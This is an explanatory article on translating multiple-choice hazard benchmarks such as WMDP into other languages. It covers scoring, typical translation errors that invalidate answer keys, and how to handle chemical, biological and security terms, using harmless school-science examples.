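# Translating Multiple-Choice Hazard Benchmarks into Other Languages

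## What hazard benchmarks measure and why they are translated

A hazard benchmark is a set of questions used to estimate a language model's knowledge of dangerous subjects, such as biological, chemical or cyber attacks. (A language model is the kind of AI system behind chatbots.) Many of these benchmarks are multiple choice so that a program can mark thousands of answers without an expert reading them. The main public example, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), is in English, but the models it tests answer questions in many languages. A translated copy measures the same thing only if every question keeps its meaning, its single correct answer and its difficulty.

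In test design, an item is one multiple-choice question with all its answer options. The stem is the part that asks the question, the key is the option marked as correct, and the distractors are the wrong options, written to look plausible to someone who does not know the answer. For example, if the stem is "Which gas do green plants take up for photosynthesis?", the key is carbon dioxide, and the distractors might be oxygen, nitrogen and hydrogen. A translator has to translate the stem and all four options together, because a mistake in any of them can leave the item with an invalid key, meaning one that is no longer the only correct answer.

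### How experts built WMDP

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published 3,668 four-option items on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. They objected that AI developers and governments kept their tests of dangerous knowledge private and limited to a few narrow scenarios, which left outside researchers with nothing to measure progress against. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, organised the work with the company Scale AI and a consortium of academic institutions, consultants and industry partners, at a cost of more than $200,000. The Center's announcement page, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, still gives the size of the first release, 4,157 items.

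The writers began with threat models, which are accounts of the steps an attacker would have to complete, and then wrote questions that the attacker might face along the way. The 1,273 biology items follow a chain from planning through laboratory work to release. The 408 chemistry items run from obtaining materials to deployment. Cybersecurity is the largest part, with 1,987 items across the stages of an intrusion. About 880 of those items concern program code, machine instructions or captured network data, and a translator has to leave much of this material exactly as it is while translating the sentences around it.

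The name includes the word "proxy" because the questions test knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. Publishing the most dangerous questions would help the people the project is meant to hinder. Similarly, someone who does well on a quiz about yeast, gluten and oven temperatures can probably bake bread, though no question contains a recipe.

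At least two experts from different organisations checked every item. Experts also flagged sensitive items, which the team dropped immediately. Two further specialists judged each question in biology and chemistry, the subjects that raised the most concern. Lawyers then reviewed the whole set against United States export controls.

This process left Li and colleagues with 122 biology questions too sensitive to publish, which they used to test the proxy idea. They compared one model's accuracy on the withheld questions with its accuracy on the public biology questions, before and after a procedure that removes knowledge from a model. The two accuracies were similar both times. This is decent support for the proxy idea in biology, but it comes from a single fairly small model and covers only the English wording. It doesn't show that a translated set would also be a good proxy.

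The well-studied benchmark most similar to WMDP is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a general English set of about 14,000 four-option test items in 57 subjects, including virology and computer security. Much of the usable evidence on translated items comes from MMLU because it has the same format as WMDP and many translations.

Many multilingual safety sets measure something other than hazardous knowledge. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes MultiJail, a set of 315 unsafe requests in 10 languages, checked by native speakers. Its score depends on whether a model can be led to comply. A badly translated request is often still recognisable as harmful, but a multiple-choice question may end up with two correct answers or none if it is translated badly. Experience with refusal tests is therefore of little use in predicting how well a knowledge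 test will work after translation.

### Scores and their meaning

There are two common ways to score WMDP. Li and colleagues show the model the stem and four lettered options, with no worked examples, and read its logits, the raw scores from which a model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. They take whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest logit as the answer. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, the documentation of a UK government library of test code, describes the second method, in which the prompt instructs the model to write a letter in a fixed format and the program computes simple accuracy. The two methods can give different results for a model with safety training. The first always yields an answer, but under the second, a model that refuses writes no letter, and the refusal can be mistaken for ignorance.

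Guessing gives 25% with four options, the chance level, so accuracy overstates knowledge. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the items and guesses evenly on the rest. Its expected accuracy is then

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}.$$

An accuracy of 55% corresponds roughly to knowing 40% of the answers and guessing the rest. The estimate is rough because a model that can rule out two wrong options does better than one guessing evenly among all four. The size of each part also limits precision. With 408 chemistry items and accuracy near 50%, sampling error alone gives a 95% margin of about five points either way, so a small gap between an English score and a translated one may be due to chance.

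The table gives accuracy in per cent. The 2024 figures come from Li and colleagues, and the 2026 figures come from *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026), a paper on suppressing unwanted knowledge.

| Model | Year of paper | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 82.2 | 55.3 | 64.7 |
| Yi-34B | 2024 | 75.3 | 49.7 | 58.6 |
| Zephyr-7B | 2024 | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2026 | 79.6 | 57.9 | 59.1 |
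| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2026 | 69.7 | 42.0 | 51.5 |

Both papers count the top-scoring letter as the model's answer, but they give the model different instructions, so a gap of two or three points between a 2024 row and a 2026 row should not carry much weight. Even so, Qwen3-14B, a small model that anyone can download, roughly matches the GPT-4 of 2024 in biology and cybersecurity. None of these models is a leading model of 2026, so the figures are better read as a lower bound on what current systems know.

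Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. They argue that a high score does not mean the model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine separate facts into a working sequence of steps, and an attacker would also need materials and equipment. They still defend measuring knowledge because laboratory automation and outsourcing may loosen those practical limits.

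A low score on a hazard benchmark is reassuring, but bad translation also lowers scores. If a model dropped from 80% in English to 50% in Swahili, an evaluator could not tell from the scores alone whether the model had trouble with Swahili or the Swahili items had invalid answer keys. If the keys were invalid, an evaluator who accepted the lower score would be treating errors in the test as evidence of safety.

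### The arguments for and against translating

A model can learn a fact but fail to produce it in some of the languages people use to question it. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*. They trained models from three families on harmless facts, many about invented people, in one language at a time, and then tested them across 174 combinations of language and script. When the question and answer were both in the training language, the probability of the correct answer rose by 0.82 on average. The gain was 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and 0.09 when both were.

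So a model can partly use a fact learned in one language to answer questions in others, and the harder part seems to be expressing the answer. It is unclear where multiple-choice items fall on that scale. A translated item has its stem and options in the new language, as in the last case, but the model only has to recognise the right option and give its letter, which is easier than composing an answer. The loss on translated WMDP items could well be smaller than those figures suggest. The experiment also used facts that the researchers had recently taught the models, which may transfer across languages less than facts that appear thousands of times in training data.

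There are reasonable arguments for not translating hazard benchmarks. A model may store much of its knowledge in a form that its languages share, in which case an English test already measures that knowledge. A person who gets a poor answer in Swahili can also use translation software to ask again in English, so a model's weakness in Swahili protects nobody. These arguments seem right for an unaltered model whose strongest language is English, and its English score is the better estimate of the worst case. They are weaker for a model trained mainly on, say, Chinese text, which may answer some questions best in Chinese.

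The argument does not hold for a model that its developers have altered. WMDP is also used to test unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer has certain knowledge. Li and colleagues introduced a method that disturbs a model's internal activity on hazardous text while holding it steady on ordinary text. It cut Zephyr-7B's biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%, close to chance, and lowered its MMLU score by only one point. Researchers still use WMDP this way. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports WMDP scores for two small models after unlearning.

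A near-chance score in English may mean that the knowledge is gone, or that the model has stopped responding to the English wording but the knowledge can still be reached another way. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity and ran an automated attack on its prompts. They recovered almost nothing, but they used only English questions. According to *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), removing a fact in one language may also remove it in others if the same parameters encode it in all of them, but traces can survive if the parameters overlap only in part. Results with harmless facts are mixed. Skow and colleagues found that facts removed in one language often remained accessible in others, while *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports one method with which removal in English carried over to every language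 tested. A translated hazard benchmark can test whether hazardous knowledge is still accessible in another language, which the English original cannot do, and this is the stronger of the two reasons for making one.

The usual reason for translating existing items, instead of having experts write new ones in each language, is to keep scores comparable. Two sets of new questions would differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to language. *MAPS* (2025), a multilingual benchmark for AI agents, translated its task instructions into 11 languages and kept the correct answers identical, so that any gap in performance could be attributed to language. This reasoning holds only if the translation added no errors, which has to be shown for each language.

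### Ways of translating an item

The cheapest option is machine translation, by a dedicated service or a language model. *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents a model that screens content for safety risks, used a translation model to convert its English test sets into eight languages, then checked that the translations kept the format and harmful intent. That may be enough for refusal tests, but WMDP would need a stricter check that each keyed answer is still the only correct option.

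In post-editing, a person corrects the machine's output. A translation may be called post-edited even when little of it was corrected this way. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) reports that in one translation of MMLU into 42 languages, human correction covered only about 20% of the machine-translated texts. The same project translated questions and answers separately, which left grammatical mismatches between them in languages such as Ukrainian. Such a mismatch can give the answer away if only one option agrees with the question in gender or case.

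Professional human translation costs more and takes longer, as *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) notes when it compares the 42-language set with MMMLU, a version of MMLU that professional translators put into 14 languages. In a hazard benchmark, even a skilled professional who has never worked in a virology laboratory can write a fluent sentence with the wrong technical term, and a reader without that training will not notice. Expert translation therefore requires a translator who knows the subject, or a translator and a specialist working together. They would have to translate 3,668 items, each with a stem and four options, or more than 18,000 pieces of text for every language.

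Transcreation rewrites an item for another country or culture, changing its references as well as its words. A question about which agency issues storm warnings in the United States might become a question about its Japanese equivalent. The new question is natural for a Japanese reader, but it has a different correct answer, so scores on the two versions can't be compared on the same basis. An evaluator has to choose between fidelity to the original item and fairness to the new audience, depending on what the score is for.

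Developers and government institutes may hold private translations of WMDP, but no documented and validated public one appears to exist in any language. Pan and Wang, for example, tested their method on WMDP, but to try it in French, Russian, Chinese and three other languages they machine-translated TOFU, a different set whose questions are about fictional authors. Much of the evidence on how translation would affect WMDP therefore comes from items on other subjects, and any statement about how WMDP would work in Hindi or Arabic is an inference from those items.

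## How translation can change the answer to a question

A translated item can replace the English one only if its key is still correct, its distractors are all still wrong, it is about as difficult as before, and its wording gives no new clue to the key. Someone who knows the subject can check the key and distractors by reading them, but difficulty is harder to judge that way because even a faithful translation can change it. For example, the stem "Which element combines with oxygen to form water?" could have the options hydrogen, nitrogen, carbon and sulphur. Hydrogen in German is *Wasserstoff*, literally "water stuff", and the German stem contains *Wasser*. The translation is accurate, but a reader who knows no chemistry can find the key by matching it to the stem.

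Outright mistakes are more common than this kind of accident. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) examined translations of MMLU and four other English benchmarks into 20 European languages, all produced by the translation service DeepL. Many of the real cases below come from their collection of faulty items. The worked examples are invented and use school science.

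### Merged options and wrong senses

Two options can become identical when the new language has one everyday word where English has two. Suppose the question is "Which quantity has a direction as well as a size?" and the options are speed, velocity, mass and temperature. German normally uses *Geschwindigkeit* for both speed and velocity, so a direct translation lists the same word twice, with only one marked correct. A model that can answer the English question then has to guess between the two and will be wrong about half the time. The translator could write "magnitude of the velocity" for speed, but "magnitude" is a clue that this option has no direction.

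Thellmann and colleagues found that the Slovenian MMLU gives two different options in a question on moral judgement the same translation. The English options "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" both became "Ni napačno, ni napačno", which means "not wrong, not wrong".

Careful translation can still merge phrasings that are distinct in English. In *On Evaluating Multilingual Compositional Generalization with Translated Datasets*, Wang and Hershcovich (2023) studied computer-generated questions for searching a database. Google Translate turned 105,461 distinct English question patterns into 99,900 Japanese ones. When they wrote their own translation rules, designed to preserve meaning, the number of Japanese patterns fell further, to 98,431. Some English distinctions disappear in ordinary Japanese, which matters in a multiple-choice item whenever the correct answer depends on one of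 them.

A translation can also use the wrong sense of an ambiguous English word. If the question is "Which of these is a mammal?" and the options are bat, robin, frog and trout, a Spanish translator should translate "bat" as *murciélago*. Software given only the word "bat" may produce *bate*, a baseball bat, which leaves the question with no correct answer. Short options are especially prone to this error because they contain no context of their own.

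Real translation errors are often subtle. In a French MMLU item, Thellmann and colleagues found "Wrong", meant as a moral judgement, translated as *Faux*, which means factually false. In the Danish version of a school science item, a shorter stopping distance became a shorter stopping time. *Recovered in Translation* lists similar mistakes in earlier Ukrainian versions of MMLU. In one, "lifespan" became "life cycle", which refers to stages of development rather than how long an animal lives. In another, the option "Only I", where "I" is a Roman numeral, became "Only me".

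Reading for fluency will not reliably catch these errors. In one of the database questions, Google Translate split the phrase "executive produce", so the Chinese sentence was about an executive who made something. Wang and Hershcovich rated 42 translated questions by hand on a five-point scale. Google's Chinese translations and those from their own system both averaged 4.2 for fluency, but Google's averaged 3.6 for preserving meaning and theirs 4.9. Rating their own system may have widened the gap, but the equal fluency scores still suggest that a reviewer who sees only the Chinese text could approve a question whose meaning has changed.

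Translation can also change numbers and symbols. Thellmann and colleagues found translations that changed two miles to three kilometres, a logical "and" sign to a hyphen, and pounds to kilograms without adjusting the prices. A unit conversion that looks helpful still invalidates the answer key if the calculation depends on the old figure.

### Lost negations and copied answer letters

Dropping a single "not" in translation can make the answer key wrong. Suppose the English question is "Which of these is not a planet?", the options are A Mars, B Venus, C the Moon and D Jupiter, and the key is C. Without the "not", the question becomes "Which of these is a planet?" Three options are now correct, and the key is the only wrong one. A model that knows which of these are planets will be marked wrong every time, while a model that guesses at random will be marked right a quarter of the time.

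Thellmann and colleagues report a Slovenian history question in which "without resolve" became "with decision", and a French one that placed the period 600 to 1450 C.E. before the common era. A translation can also keep the negation but make the question harder to read. Translators working on *XTREME-R* (2021), a multilingual test suite, inserted words into fixed sentence patterns, and one Japanese question came out as roughly "Who is more not calm?" A capable model will probably work out what that means, but the item now also tests whether the model can understand awkward Japanese.

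The planet example also shows why a matching answer key proves very little. A benchmark file usually stores the key as a letter or position number, which a translation program copies unchanged. A check that compares the English and translated keys will therefore pass every item, however badly it was translated. Someone has to answer the translated question using only the translated text to find out whether the key is still right.

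If a model chooses C in both languages, that is no better evidence, because the model may have recognised the public English item from its training or guessed what the garbled translation was meant to ask.

Translation sometimes changes the letters that label the options. *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* (2025) describes how a language model translated a multiple-choice test of basic mechanics and, in several languages, replaced some or all of the Latin option letters with local ones. In Russian, the first four letters of the alphabet are А, Б, В and Г, and the third looks like a Latin B. A person marking by eye could mistake a correct choice of the third option for the second, and a program that looks for Latin letters would find no answer.

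### Grammar that points to the key

Grammar can reveal the correct answer even when every word has the right meaning. For example, the stem "The organ that pumps blood is the …" might have the options heart, skin, tongue and bladder. In Spanish, the article before the gap must match the gender of the noun that follows. If the translation uses the masculine *el*, only *corazón* (heart) fits, because the other three nouns are feminine, so a model can answer correctly from grammar alone. If the translation uses the feminine *la*, the grammar rules out the correct answer and favors the three wrong ones.

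*Recovered in Translation* gives an example from Winogrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences with two options each. In the example, people feared that wine would ruin a bed and a blanket, and the reader has to say which one was not ruined. The verb in the Ukrainian version had a neuter ending, which revealed the answer because the word for bed is neuter and the word for blanket is feminine.

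The paper recommends translating the stem and the options together. That helps, but it isn't enough in this case, because a Ukrainian past-tense verb has to take some ending. The project's new version printed all the possible endings side by side. In the Spanish example, moving the article from the stem into each option would be enough. The translators of *XTREME-R* wrote separate masculine and feminine versions of some sentence patterns. Partly for reasons like this, some languages needed far more text than others. Russian took 1,043 words of translation, compared with about 550 for a typical language.

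The tested models scored 3.4 points higher on average on the project's new Winogrande translations than on older ones, even though one would expect closing such leaks to lower scores. The project had repaired other faults at the same time, and a misleading ending can steer a model away from the correct answer as well as towards it. The rise therefore doesn't show how much the leaks had affected scores.

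A gender error can also change the facts of a question. A medical item in the French MMLU is about a 14-year-old boy who has developed breasts. Thellmann and colleagues found that the French stem later refers to him as *cette patiente*, a female patient. Breast development would have a different explanation in a female patient.

### Surface clues already in the English items

The English original may also contain clues to the correct answers, as WMDP does. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether models trained without certain biology texts lacked the knowledge, so they first checked how many of WMDP's biology items could be answered correctly without it. Always choosing the longest option gives 46%, nearly twice the chance level. Three language models that saw only the options, without the stem, scored between 50% and 55%.

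All three chose the key without seeing the question on 405 of the 1,273 items. Independent guessing would produce about 20 such items. O'Brien and colleagues removed those items and kept the other 868 as a more robust subset.

These results do not mean that a third of the biology items test nothing. A model can infer what the question probably was from the four options, and if it knows some biology, it may recognise the one true statement among them. Some of the 405 items may be easy. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for at least one of the three models, whose stated training cutoff was December 2023, before WMDP was published. Even so, the length rule alone scores 46%, which is far too high for a test of knowledge.

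Translation can weaken, preserve or create such a clue. A long English option usually becomes a long translated option, so I expect much of the length clue to remain.

 

Translation can create a length clue when one option has no short equivalent in the new language. Suppose the stem is "Which instrument measures air pressure?" and the options are barometer, thermometer, hygrometer and anemometer. If the new language has no familiar word for barometer, a translator may add a short explanation after it, making the key both the longest option and the only one with a note. Specialist vocabulary makes this more likely. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests knowledge behind early reading and writing, has rules to prevent this. All four options get an explanatory note or none do, their lengths stay within about 15 characters of one another, and the key is never the longest.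 Item writers also cover the stem and rewrite the item if they can still identify the answer. The 15-character limit would need adjusting for Chinese, where 15 characters can hold a whole sentence.

A program can look for some of these clues in every language. *The Belebele Benchmark* (2023), a reading test in 122 language variants, compared the length of correct and wrong answers and counted the words each shared with the question and the other options. Running the longest-option rule on a translated WMDP would take minutes and require no knowledge of biology.

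Losing the clues could lower a score considerably. O'Brien and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, scored 72.4% on all the biology items, 89.1% on the 405 that the three models had guessed, and 64.6% on the rest. If translation removed every clue and the model then did no better on the 405 than on the rest, its score would fall by nearly eight points, even though every answer key was still valid and the model had lost no knowledge. This is a rough upper estimate, since some of the 405 are probably easy for other reasons.

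Clues cause the opposite problem in tests of unlearning. The unlearned Zephyr-7B scored near chance in English, well below the 46% that the length rule gives, so it was evidently not using that rule. A score of 45% from the same model in another language could mean that hazardous knowledge survived in that language, or only that the model had recovered its ability to pick long answers.

### What invalid items do to a score

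Suppose a model has accuracy $p$ on sound items and $q$ on items with an invalid key, and a share $e$ of the items is invalid. Out of $N$ items, it scores $(1-e)Np$ points on the sound ones and $eNq$ on the others. Dividing by $N$ gives the observed accuracy:

$$a = (1-e)p + eq.$$

The score therefore falls by $p - a = e(p-q)$. With $p = 0.80$, $e = 0.05$ and $q = 0.25$, the observed accuracy is 77.25%, a fall of 2.75 points. On the 1,273 biology items, the standard error of a score near 80% is

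$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{1273}} \approx 0.011,$$

or about 1.1 points. Five bad items in a hundred can thus move the score by more than twice the sampling error. Adding more items reduces the sampling error, but the fall stays the same if the new items are just as faulty.

The value of $q$ depends on how translation damaged the item. It is near zero for a knowledgeable model when the translation dropped a "not", around 0.25 when the item no longer makes sense and the model guesses, and about 0.5 when the correct answer and a distractor now mean the same thing. The table gives the observed accuracy, in per cent, of a model that scores 80% on sound items.

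| Share of invalid items | $q = 0$ | $q = 0.25$ | $q = 0.50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76.0 | 77.25 | 78.5 |
| 10% | 72.0 | 74.5 | 77.0 |
| 20% | 64.0 | 69.0 | 74.0 |

These are averages, and guesses on a single item are rarely spread evenly over its options. In *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI*, the model's wrong answers clustered on particular options.

$q$ can also be much higher than 0.5, because a model may still pick the old key. Given the options baseball bat, robin, frog and trout, a strong model may guess that the translator meant the animal. It may also remember the English item or use a length clue that survived translation. If $q$ equals $p$, the invalid items don't affect the score. Translation can also add clues that hide the damage. In the example, the score would regain the 2.75 points if grammar gave away the key in about 14% of the items and the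 model got all of those right. A translated score that matches the English one is therefore weak evidence that the translation is sound.

Thellmann and colleagues estimated how much real translation errors lower accuracy by comparing eight models' answers on English items and their translations, controlling for whether each model had solved the English original. Models were 6 to 8 percentage points less likely to answer correctly when the translation had at least one error. GPT-5.2, one of the language models used to find errors, flagged at least one error in 63% of the translated cases, which implies an overall loss of about 4.3 percentage points.

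A loss of about seven points per faulty item is far below the 55 points in the worked example, where $p - q$ is 0.55, probably because most marked errors are awkward phrases or small slips that leave the key intact. If those errors have no effect on the score and an invalid key lowers it by 40 to 55 points, between one in eight and one in six of the marked items would have an invalid key. This is a crude calculation from a correlation, and one of the three benchmarks behind it requires worked-out answers and has no options. Still, it suggests that a count of translation errors is a poor substitute for a count of invalid keys.

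The same analysis found that translation errors hardly changed the order in which the models ranked. That helps someone choosing the best model for Slovenian, but a hazard benchmark is mostly used to judge how much a model knows, and for that the score matters more than the ranking. Suppose a developer adds safeguards to any model scoring above 75%. A model that would score 80% on sound items scores 74.5% if a tenth of the translated items are invalid and it guesses on those, so the developer wouldn't add the safeguards. An error in the other direction would lead the developer to add unnecessary precautions to a harmless model, which is a smaller problem than releasing a model whose knowledge the test had understated.

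## Translating chemical, biological and security terms

A translator can often replace an ordinary word with a near synonym because the rest of the sentence keeps the meaning clear. This works much less often with specialist terms, because chemists, biologists and programmers have agreed on particular forms, and a sensible paraphrase may refer to something else or to nothing at all. Many of these terms are also rare in the text used to train translation software.

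A contest run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) gives some idea of the difference between translating specialist terms and everyday words. For its 2025 terminology task, WMT (2025) announced finance and computing texts in five language pairs. Systems translated with no word list, with a list of the correct specialist terms, and with a list of words picked at random from the text. *Lingua Custodi's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (2025) describes an entry built from two small language models. The models used the required translation for about 40 to 55% of the terms when given the specialist list, and for 77 to 96% when given the random words, which were mostly everyday ones. Larger systems do better. *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task* (Semenov, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that tests on single sentences are close to saturated, though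 long financial documents still cause trouble.

Most of the evidence on specialist translation, including the WMT texts, comes from running text rather than test items. Other studies use bare lists of names. Running text probably makes translation look easier than it is for short answer options, which have little context.

### Chemical names

A systematic chemical name follows rules that link it to the compound's structure, so a chemist can draw the molecule from the name alone. All other names in use are trivial names. For example, "sodium hydroxide" is a systematic name, while "lye" and "caustic soda" are trivial names for essentially the same substance (Schlecht, 2023, *Chemical Names, Chemical Structures*, a talk for translators).

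If the stem is "What is the systematic name of caustic soda?", a translator who replaces "caustic soda" with the local term for sodium hydroxide puts the answer in the stem. The dictionary can also mislead translators. Schlecht gives *lejía* as the Spanish for lye, but most people in Spain now use that word for household bleach, a different substance.

A single letter can change which compound a systematic name refers to. Ethane, ethene and ethyne are three different gases. In Chinese, methane is 甲烷 and ethane is 乙烷, so a translation with one wrong character can name the wrong compound.

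The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) publishes its naming rules in English, and chemists adapt them to other languages. Bernardo Herold's article *Lost in Nomenclature Translation*, in Chemistry International (2013), explains why a translator can't convert a name piece by piece. His example is 3-methyl-5-phenylpyridine, a ring of atoms with two groups attached. The rules list the groups alphabetically and number the ring accordingly. "Phenyl" becomes *fenil* in Spanish, which comes before *metil*, so the correct Spanish name is *3-fenil-5-metilpiridina*, with the numbers swapped.

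Herold notes that the incorrect Spanish names still lead a chemist to the right molecule, so a naming error doesn't always spoil an item. But a correct translation can make the answer key wrong. If the stem is "In 3-methyl-5-phenylpyridine, which group is at position 3?", the key is methyl. In the correct Spanish version, the group at position 3 is phenyl, so the key copied from the English file is wrong.

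Different English terms can also have the same translation, as "speed" and "velocity" do in German. Benzyl is a group of atoms and benzil is a complete compound, but Herold points out that Spanish, Italian and Portuguese spelling can't distinguish the two names.

Spaces also carry meaning. The English name "dimethyl dimethylmalonate" has a space between its two parts. German chemists join the parts into one word and use added numbers to mark the division, so the correct form is *Dimethyl-2,2-dimethylmalonat*.

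A correctly translated name can also remove a hint. Suppose the question is which of four acids contains a benzene ring, and the correct answer is benzoic acid. The English name is a strong hint. The Chinese name, 苯甲酸, keeps the hint because it begins with the character for benzene. The Japanese name, 安息香酸, removes it because it refers to a fragrant resin instead.

### How well software translates chemical names

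Sayle (2009), in *Foreign Language Translation of Chemical Nomenclature by Computer*, described software that translates chemical names and the difficulties of languages including German, Japanese, Chinese, Polish and Hungarian. His program, Lexichem, translated more than 250,000 names from English into seven other languages and back with 98% accuracy (American Chemical Society press release, *New computer program promises to be 'Rosetta Stone' for chemical names*, 2009). According to OpenEye's *Translating Names Between Languages*, the current version converts a name into American English first, if it isn't English already, and then into the target language.

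An accuracy of 98% is less comfortable for test items than it sounds. If all four options are chemical names and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is

$$0.98^4 \approx 0.92.$$

About eight such items in a hundred would contain a wrong name. The true figure could be higher or lower, because translating a name into Spanish and back is an imperfect test. If a program merged benzyl and benzil, the test would reveal it, since the program can't recover both from one Spanish word. But if a program always used the same wrong Spanish word for a group and always converted it back to the right English one, the error wouldn't show.

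Names are harder to translate inside real documents. Sayle and Lowe (2012), in *Translating IUPAC-like Chemical Nomenclature to and from Simplified Chinese*, used a Chinese patent that lists 168 compounds and has an English counterpart. Their name-recognition software identified 144 of the compounds from the English text, 71 from the Chinese text translated with their own conversion rules, and none from Google Translate's English version of the Chinese text. Some of the loss came from scanning errors in the Chinese file, which a benchmark stored as digital text wouldn't have. The software also needs nearly perfect spelling, so a chemist might have understood names that it rejected. Google Translate has changed a great deal since 2012.

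Xu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Neural machine translation of chemical nomenclature between English and Chinese*, compared an existing rule-based program with two small neural networks they trained on pairs of names. The rule-based program splits a name into fragments, translates each one and reassembles them. The table gives their percentage results for 6,079 names translated from English into Chinese. For the last column, a checker judged 100 names from each system without knowing which system had produced them.

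| System | Names it could translate | Matched a recorded translation | Correct in the blind check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 76.0 | 45.2 | 80 |
| Convolutional network | 100 | 84.4 | 90 |
| LSTM network | 100 | 90.8 | 89 |

The networks look clearly better, but the first column shows that they nearly always produce an answer, right or wrong, whereas the rule-based program produced nothing for about a quarter of the names. Translating in the other direction, one network turned a methyl ester into a diethyl ester. For a benchmark, a blank is safer than a wrong name because the team can see which names need a chemist.

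The rule-based program's score rises from 45 to 80 mainly because many compounds have more than one acceptable name. *Communication and re-use of chemical information in bioscience* gives the example of "2-methyl-phenol" and "2-hydroxy-toluene", two names for the same compound. An automatic comparison with a list of approved translations will therefore reject many good ones.

General translation systems had improved by 2023. Schlecht ran a passage from a Japanese patent through Google Translate, Bing, DeepL and ChatGPT, and the errors he found were mostly wrong capitals and extra spaces. He considered these quick to fix, which is fair for a translator who knows chemistry. But he tested only one passage, and an extra or missing space in a name like "dimethyl malonate" can change the compound.

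### Species, genes and abbreviations

Biologists give every species a Latin name, which translators should leave unchanged. Common names are less reliable. *A review of issues of nomenclature and taxonomy of Hypericum perforatum L*, a paper on St John's wort, describes common names in general as "unregulated and non-specific".

Suppose an American item asks which bird lays plain blue eggs, and the options are robin, barn owl, kingfisher and woodpecker. The key is robin, meaning the American species. A German translator will probably write *Rotkehlchen*, the European robin, whose eggs are pale and speckled. The item then has no correct answer. Adding the Latin name, *Turdus migratorius*, would make the species clear, but it would also help a model that knows the bird only by its Latin name. As with explanatory notes, every option would then need a Latin name, in the English item as well as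 the German one.

Gene names are easy to mistranslate because many of them look like ordinary words. The symbol for the human gene that encodes the enzyme catalase is CAT, and one of the best-known fruit fly genes is named *white*. If translation software renders these as an animal and a colour, the reference to the gene is lost. Capitalisation also needs to be preserved, since the symbols for the human and mouse versions of a gene often differ only in their capital letters. There seem to be no published figures on how often translation software makes these mistakes.

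Some abbreviations change in translation. DNA becomes *ADN* in Spanish and French, while PCR, a method of copying DNA, usually stays PCR. Other terms have no settled equivalent. For the cutting and rejoining of RNA, Spanish-speaking biologists may write *splicing*, *ayuste* or a phrase meaning "cut and join". A translator has to find out which term specialists use, because a model may answer questions about the process well under one name and very poorly under another.

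Rare terms appear to carry the greatest risk of serious mistranslation. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), experts in Greek judged how three commercial language models translated medical and philosophical prose by the ancient physician Galen. Critical errors occurred mostly in terms for body parts, diseases and the properties of substances that seldom appear in surviving Greek literature. Where more than 30% of the terms in a passage were rare, all three models failed badly. As with the Chinese database questions, fluent wording could hide the mistakes. The sample was small, and Ancient Greek is an extreme case. The results are still worrying for WMDP, because its items contain many uncommon terms and may be translated into languages with little technical literature.

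*HealMed* (2026) is more relevant here because it uses medical test items, in nine languages. It reports that machine-translated and expert-reviewed versions gave different estimates of how well 14 language models performed. However, it did not rate terminology separately, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from specialist terms.

### Code, commands and borrowed words

In cybersecurity, the main risk is translating text that should stay in English. If a question asks which Unix command displays a file and the options are `cat`, `sort`, `find` and `date`, a Spanish version that turns `cat` into *gato* and `sort` into *ordenar* makes no sense. WMDP contains a lot of code, so this risk applies to more than a few items.

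Older software often made this mistake. *Translation into any natural language of the error messages* (2015) found that Google Translate translated command words, such as OPEN and REWIND, inside computer error messages 9% of the time for German, 23% for French, 41% for Chinese and 68% for Hindi. It also found that Google translated the same phrase correctly in one French message and absurdly in another. In a benchmark, such inconsistency could give a term one translation in the stem and another in the key.

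These rates are more than ten years old and shouldn't be read as current. *Towards Better Understanding of Cybercrime* (2024) suggests that the problem had become easier to control by the time language models could follow instructions. Google Translate still altered web addresses in messages from politically motivated hackers, in one case turning "espreso" into "Espresso". A language model told to leave the addresses alone did so, both before and after extra training. The paper gives these as examples, not error rates.

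Security specialists in many countries borrow English words such as "phishing" or "exploit", and a translator may replace them with a native word that is in the dictionary but seldom used at work. French has an official word for phishing, *hameçonnage*, but many French speakers say "phishing". A strong model will know both. Using a native word is riskier for a newer term, because the translator may have to invent one that no model has seen.

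Specialists also do not always divide up a subject in the same way in different languages. *Using Deep Neural Networks to Translate Multi-lingual Threat Intelligence* (2018) notes that definitions of cybersecurity terms differ between languages and cultures. French specialists, for example, use *déchiffrer* for reading an encrypted message with the key and *décrypter* for breaking it without one. English "decrypt" normally means *déchiffrer*, but *décrypter* looks like the obvious translation. Using it would turn an item about the ordinary use of a key into one about code-breaking.

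### When the options are nearly synonyms

The best distractors are close in meaning to the correct answer, so the best items are the easiest to damage in translation. An example is the question "Which process requires a secret key to reverse?", with the options encryption, encoding, compression and hashing. Spanish speakers sometimes use *codificar* for both encoding and encrypting. In an article about protecting a file with a password, this would do no harm, because the password makes the meaning clear. But the item tests whether someone knows the difference between encoding and encrypting, and it can't do that if the translation blurs the two.

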